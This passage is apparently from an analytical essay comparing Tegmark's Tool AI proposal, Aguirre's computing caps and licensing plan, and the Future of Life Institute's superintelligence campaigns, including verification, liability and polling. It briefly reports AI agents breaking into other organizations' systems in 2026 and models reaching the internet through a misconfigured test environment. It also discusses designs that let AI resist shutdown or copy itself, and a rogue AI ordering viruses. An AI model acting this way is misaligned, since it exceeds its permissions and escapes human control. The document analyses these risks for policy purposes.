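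Gordon is right that the definition assumes the hard part. It still makes sense as a legal test, just as a law against selling unapproved drugs makes sense before anyone knows which drugs will be approved. But Tegmark also predicts that Tool AI can deliver almost everything people want, which is true only if very useful systems can pass the test. No maker of a general-purpose chatbot has offered a quantitative guarantee that people can control it, so a regulator who applied the top standard to today's chatbots might have to take them off the market.

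Another commenter, Tamsin, objected that people could use a controllable tool to build an uncontrollable one, and that even a benign superassistant is "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted superassistants, but said they could allow more limited ones that would still be very helpful. This concession is bigger than it sounds, because coding assistants are among the most useful AI products and AI companies already use them to build their next models.

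The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, argues that turning a tool into an agent takes almost no work. A user can ask the tool for the best action, have it write the answer as robot commands, and add a simple loop that runs the commands and asks again. Most current AI agents are language models running in such a loop. They aren't tools by Karnofsky's definition, because they act, or by Tegmark's, because nobody has guaranteed that people can control them. They aren't AGI either, so a policy of promoting tools and holding back AGI leaves it unclear how to treat them. Tegmark's tiers could cover them if regulators assessed the model together with its loop and permissions. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that a system too complicated to verify could be required to prove that each action is safe before taking it.

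Agents may also be better products. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a tool that waits for a person to approve every action will be slower than an agent that doesn't. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose what data to learn from and how to use their computing time. Coding agents seem to support this, since they can run a program, read the error and try again. Tegmark can reply that the law would remove this advantage, because a company gains little from a product it can't sell. That is a good answer within one country, but between rival countries it works only if both adopt the standards, which depends on his argument that China would hold back.

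Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that verified software need not be less capable than a neural network. They think networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and that ordinary software could run an algorithm equally well once training has found it. *Formal Verification is Overrated* disputes this and predicts that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. The skeptical view seems more likely to be right until someone converts a large model into verified code without losing much of its ability.

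### Specifying "harmless"

The sorting program is easy to specify, but much of what people want from a safe AI is not. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. *Formal Verification is Overrated* replies that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A proof would need a mathematical model of the body, and someone would have to show that the model was accurate enough.

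Omohundro has answered that he meant for a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would approve a list, and the machine would need only a proof that it makes nothing else. This is a much more realistic specification, and it could stop a rogue AI from ordering a known or newly designed virus. But the proof would show only that the machine keeps to the board's list, and the board could be mistaken about which DNA is harmless. The board would also have to assess every new sequence that AI designed for a medicine, and new cures are one of the main benefits Tegmark expects from Tool AI.

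Karnofsky had raised the general problem in 2012, when he quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Dai feared that researchers would prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that they had defined "safety" wrongly. He noted that this still happened often in cryptography after decades of research. Automatic checkers have largely solved the problem of wrong proofs, but not that of wrong definitions.

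Tegmark and Omohundro answer that verification could greatly improve safety before anyone knows how to specify "don't harm humans". For example, it is fairly easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Computer security is probably the best case for their method. Verified software would make it harder for AI agents to break into other organizations' systems, as they did in 2026. But it would not have corrected the misconfigured test environment that let some of Anthropic's models reach the internet.

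### How much tools can deliver

Tegmark has repeated his claim about the benefits since 2024. The abstract of his May 2025 keynote, Unleash's *Tool AI*, states that developers can build virtually all the applications people are most excited about, from new cures to helpful robots, as safe and controllable tools.

Two mathematical results from 2026 partly support Tegmark. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, along with a version for Lean, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with the main result proved in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). In both cases mathematicians had to trust Lean rather than the AI, and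 to check that the formal statement matched the conjecture. That check is easier than specifying a new program because mathematicians had studied these conjectures for years.

However, general models, not narrow mathematical tools, found these proofs. Lean protects people who use a proof from mistakes in it, but it doesn't stop the model that wrote the proof from escaping or helping to build a more dangerous model. Tegmark's standards might have delayed these results by restricting the development of the models that produced them.

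The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with his claim. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vericoding wouldn't help much with this kind of work, because clients can't write a formal specification for a good design or video, even though they can recognize one. Narrower tools might do some of it, but a single general agent that can take on very different projects is worth a lot to customers.

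Tegmark's argument could hold even if tools provided only half of AGI's benefits, because he wrote that AGI wouldn't add enough value to justify risking permanent loss of control. But waiting for AGI would then mean giving up much more than he suggests, and companies and governments would have a stronger reason to break the rules.

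## How Tegmark's case compares with Aguirre's and with the Future of Life Institute's position

Anthony Aguirre, another FLI co-founder, has worked out in more detail how governments could make such rules hard to break. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and that developers should build Tool AI instead. He published the first version in November 2023, eleven months before *The Hopium Wars*, and he thanks Tegmark for commenting on the manuscript of the March 2025 version. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately.

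### Three properties and a limit on computing power

Aguirre sometimes writes AGI as "A-G-I", for autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he thinks are most dangerous in combination. A system has high autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight. It has high generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and high intelligence if it matches human experts. Full AGI combines all three at or above the level of top experts, which is a higher bar than Tegmark's.

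Tool AI does not combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, is intelligent but narrow and passive. A driverless car acts on its own but can only drive. GPT-4 was general, but Aguirre rates it weak in both autonomy and intelligence.

A regulator could apply this test more easily than Tegmark's, because it is easier to observe what a system can do than to prove that people can control it. The test also covers AI agents, which fit neither of Tegmark's categories well. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, so a company couldn't make its model count as a tool just by selling it without the loop that turns it into an agent. The best agents of 2026 are autonomous and general by this standard, and they match experts in enough fields that they probably have all three properties already.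 Aguirre concedes that the combination is hard to avoid, since greatly improving a system in one respect tends to improve it in the others.

Aguirre also thinks people won't agree on exactly when AGI exists, so he adds limits on computing power to his definition, measured in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, including the training of the model and of any larger model whose output it learned from. No system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the first limit, and that the second limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

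He argues that these limits are enforceable because so few companies make advanced chips. Only ASML makes the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. The chips could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list and to show roughly where they are. If a chip responds to a signal within a thousandth of a second, it can't be more than about 150 kilometers away, because nothing travels faster than light.

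The limits would become less useful as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, regulators would have to cut the training limit about a hundredfold in five years, to half of what GPT-4 needed, just to hold capability steady. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit, but the caps only postpone the same difficulty that the commenter Nathan raised about Tegmark's bans.

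Regulation also takes time (the EU needed about three and a half years to pass its AI Act and bring it into force), so Aguirre wants to start with liability. Anyone who built or ran a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even without proof that they had been careless. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A company could return to ordinary liability through a "safe harbor" if it showed that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Strict liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent accidents that they expect to survive, but no company could compensate people for a permanent loss of control. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks.

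Aguirre wants tiered licenses for systems below the computing caps. Developers would not need permission to train a system that is strong in only one of the three properties. For a system strong in two, they would have to register the training and later submit a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is low enough. A system strong in all three would need approval before training and a guaranteed limit on that risk before release. Anything above the caps would be illegal until countries agreed to raise them. So although Aguirre writes that "we must not build AGI", his tiers, like Tegmark's standards, would let a company build AGI if it could show that the system was safe.

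### Why they oppose the race, and how they would end it

Like Tegmark, Aguirre uses the term "suicide race", for much the same reason, and wants quantitative safety guarantees. He cites Tegmark and Omohundro's work on formal proof as a possible source of these guarantees, but he calls it "a very ambitious program" that works today only for quite short pieces of software and simple properties.

Both men think that people would lose little by waiting for AGI. Aguirre reasons that if AGI offers something that tools can't, people can still have it later, whereas they might not recover from building it too soon. That argument is good when applied to humanity as a whole, but not when applied to people who would die of a disease in the meantime. Aguirre acknowledges this more openly than Tegmark does, calling slower progress on curing diseases "a real cost".

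Tegmark and Aguirre differ on what would happen if somebody learned to control AGI. Tegmark's argument against racing depends on AGI arriving before anyone can control it. Aguirre thinks the race would be disastrous even if AGI were perfectly obedient, because the winner would have to stop every other country from building its own. A nuclear-armed government that saw a rival nearing such power would have a strong motive to sabotage or attack the project. Aguirre's argument is a better answer to Amodei than Tegmark's, since Amodei's plan assumes that the leading coalition controls its AI. In the earlier worked example, a country that won the race with its AGI under control gained 10 points. If Aguirre is right about the risk of war, that number should be much lower and perhaps negative.

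Tegmark expects the United States and China each to hold AGI back out of self-interest and to harmonize their rules later. Aguirre also wants both to decide independently against superintelligence, but he thinks they would then need a treaty with strong verification. In his example, the American government tells companies not to start training runs above the limit and urges other countries to do the same. It then negotiates with China and others to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and chips eventually report their computing use directly to that agency. Aguirre's plan addresses the worry about secret military projects much better than Tegmark's does.

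Aguirre also explains what the United States could do if China refused, which Tegmark did not do when Akash asked him. The United States would indicate in advance that it might lift its pause if other countries did not comply. This is an odd threat to make in a suicide race, because if racing is worse than holding back whatever the rival does, the United States would only hurt itself by carrying it out. The threat makes more sense if Aguirre thinks that American leaders will not fully accept his view of the payoffs.

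### Whether people could manage powerful tools

Tegmark mostly presents Tool AI as the safe alternative. Aguirre asks whether people could manage it and answers with "a clear...maybe". He discusses the problems at length in *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the website for his essay Keep The Future Human. He warns that controllable AI could help people make chemical weapons, impersonate others or manipulate customers. He also expects "huge labor displacement" over years, even without AGI, and thinks governments will probably have to provide some form of universal basic income or assets.

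Aguirre also worries that AI will concentrate power in a few companies or governments. He doubts that releasing models freely would prevent this, partly because users can remove a model's safeguards once they have a copy. He suggests publicly owned AI, payments to the people whose data trained the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. These proposals are less detailed than his computing caps, but they address a danger that Tegmark's safety standards mostly don't cover, which is that a company could fully control its AI and still use it to dominate everyone else.

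In March 2025, Aguirre concluded that tools are "probably manageable" as long as they remain about as powerful as the best systems of that time. Models have become far more capable since then, so his cautious optimism may no longer apply to the systems companies now sell.

Tegmark has since borrowed Aguirre's definition. According to Web Summit's AI-generated summary of his November 2025 talk in Lisbon, he described domain intelligence, generality and autonomy as AI's three "superpowers". He called controllable systems with one or two of them tools that complement people, and said AI with all three could replace people entirely. This definition is easier to explain than a quantitative guarantee, but a system with only two of the properties isn't necessarily safe. Aguirre warns that such systems would take major efforts to manage, and he would put an expert virology AI in a higher tier even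 if it were narrow and passive. Tegmark's original approach works better for that case, because he accepts limits on tools that are controllable but dangerous.

### FLI's official position

The Future of Life Institute's official position, *Our Position on AI* (2024), is older than *The Hopium Wars* and in some ways stricter than Tegmark's or Aguirre's proposal. The institute supports a pause on frontier AI experiments, meaning training runs for the next generation of models, until there is adequate oversight, and a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years. After the moratorium, developers would still need provable safety guarantees and the consent of a worldwide public process. Aguirre describes his essay as compatible with this position, but not as an official statement of it.

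| | Tegmark (2024) | Aguirre (2025) | FLI (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to wait | AGI | Systems with all three properties, and anything above the computing caps | New frontier training runs, and superintelligence |
| What would end the wait | A quantitative guarantee of control | An approved safety case, or an international decision to raise the caps | Adequate oversight for frontier training. For superintelligence, at least 15 years, safety guarantees and global consent |
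| Main means | Approval of products, as for drugs | Computing caps, liability and licenses | A pause and a moratorium, with licensing and liability |

The three positions have compatible aims but would allow different things. If someone proved tomorrow that an AGI was controllable, Tegmark's standards would let its developer sell it, while FLI would still delay superintelligence until the 15 years were over. In 2025 Aguirre's cap would have allowed training runs about 50 times larger than GPT-4's, and FLI's pause would have stopped them. Tegmark wanted Tool AI developed at full speed, which is hard to combine with a pause on frontier training because developers make many of the best tools from frontier models.

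FLI accepts AI tools, arguing that the vast majority of what people want from AI doesn't require "runaway general AI capabilities" and that existing general-purpose models, with specialized training, could already do a great deal for health and science. It also treats "superhuman AGI" and superintelligence as the same thing.

### From AGI to superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers would build it "safely and controllably". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, covered the launch on October 22.

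The sentence doesn't mention AGI, which was the target of Tegmark's essay a year earlier. FLI's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Tegmark's definition of AGI covered more, essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would therefore apply to an AI that beat every human at most tasks but failed badly at a few, although Tegmark wouldn't have called it AGI. The statement would allow an AI that only equaled people at everything, which would be AGI in his sense.

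The second case is more worrying. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, as Aguirre also expects, a prohibition that allows AGI would leave governments very little time to act. FLI may have chosen the narrower target because more people would sign. The list of signatories is broad, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates also signed. By November 2026, the count on FLI's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, had reached 134,015.

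FLI published a national poll with the statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark drew a much larger figure from the poll, saying in the press release that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". In Lisbon he called controllable tools "the 95% AI".

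The 95% seems to be everyone except the 5% who liked the status quo. It would therefore include people who were unsure and people who wanted only modest rules. People can also dislike unregulated development without preferring tools to superintelligence. The 64% figure fits his claim without exaggeration and is still a clear majority.

According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, critics including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also objected that the statement gave no specific means of carrying out a moratorium, which would be very difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Tegmark similarly argued that experts could word the law once there was the political will for one.

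Alexander's reply reasonably defends a one-sentence statement, and Aguirre had published a detailed plan seven months earlier. But Ball's objection still counts against the campaign as a whole. Signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to computing caps, chips that report to an international agency or a treaty with China, and many of the signatories might reject some of these. The statement is good evidence that many people worry about superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that they support any particular way to stop it.

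### Two camps or two plans

Shortly after the launch, Tegmark used the statement to divide the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because its members think someone will build superintelligence anyway and their own company or country should do it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. He thought Camp A tended to favor voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards. He also noted that none of the chief executives of America's frontier AI companies had accepted his invitation to sign.

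*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a response on LessWrong, argues that this framing is counterproductive. Its author instead distinguishes two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. One person can support both. The author is pessimistic about alignment and favors Plan 1, but worries that asking people to choose a side will push those who sincerely work on Plan 2 closer to people who mainly want the status of building superintelligence first. The author also believes Plan 2 gets far more money, so even someone with more faith in Plan 2 might do more good by supporting Plan 1.

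The two plans describe Amodei's position in late 2026 better than the two camps do. He would back a verifiable global freeze, he wants legislation, and he keeps building frontier models in the meantime. Tegmark's division is still useful for one decision, whether a company should stop if its rivals won't. A commenter on the response pointed out that the plans conflict there too, because someone who trusts their own side's alignment work and isn't trying to stop the race has a reason to go faster.

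Another commenter listed reasons why thoughtful people hesitate to support a pause. A long pause might become unstable, or create a bureaucracy that makes it harder to do anything sensible with AI. World leaders might refuse to act until they saw a frightening demonstration, and someone would have to build it first. Events in 2026 gave the last reason some support. Governments had heard warnings about superintelligence for years, but 22 countries signed a joint call for human control of AI only after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

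### FLI's campaigns in 2026

In March 2026 FLI launched *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* with a coalition that included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Its preamble contrasts a "race to replace" people with a path on which "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" increase what people can do. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a partner's campaign page, reproduces the declaration's section on human control. That section repeats both conditions of the superintelligence statement, calls for off-switches, and rejects designs that let AI systems copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

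Under the same section, highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" would need independent review before development. This combines Tegmark's test with one of Aguirre's three properties, but it doesn't require a quantitative guarantee or set a computing cap. In a poll released with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% of Americans agreed with prohibiting superintelligence on the statement's two conditions and 9% disagreed. About a fifth took neither side, which is also why "95%" was misleading.

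By the summer FLI was concentrating on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. In June, Anthropic warned that this posed massive risks to society and urged companies to consider slowing down. FLI then referred back to its 2023 letter in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026). Focusing on self-improvement partly fixes the weakness in the superintelligence statement, because stopping it would stop the process that could turn AGI into superintelligence.

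FLI made more detailed demands in September, when AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement. He also wanted licenses that require companies to guarantee control before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. FLI identifies Aguirre as its president and CEO in its 2026 statements, so his wording is now probably a better guide to its policy than Tegmark's.

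Four days later Brakel, FLI's policy director, responded to the 22 countries' declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he asked governments to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. This is milder than Aguirre's proposed halt, and neither man explained where ordinary coding help ends and self-improvement begins.

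FLI's campaigns still mention Tool AI, though mostly as a promise. Aguirre ended his September statement by saying people can build "controllable AI tools" that cure diseases and drive scientific discovery, but he didn't define them. Brakel didn't mention tools. He asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. This proposal comes from Aguirre's plan and goes well beyond Tegmark's 2024 argument, which relied on self-interest.
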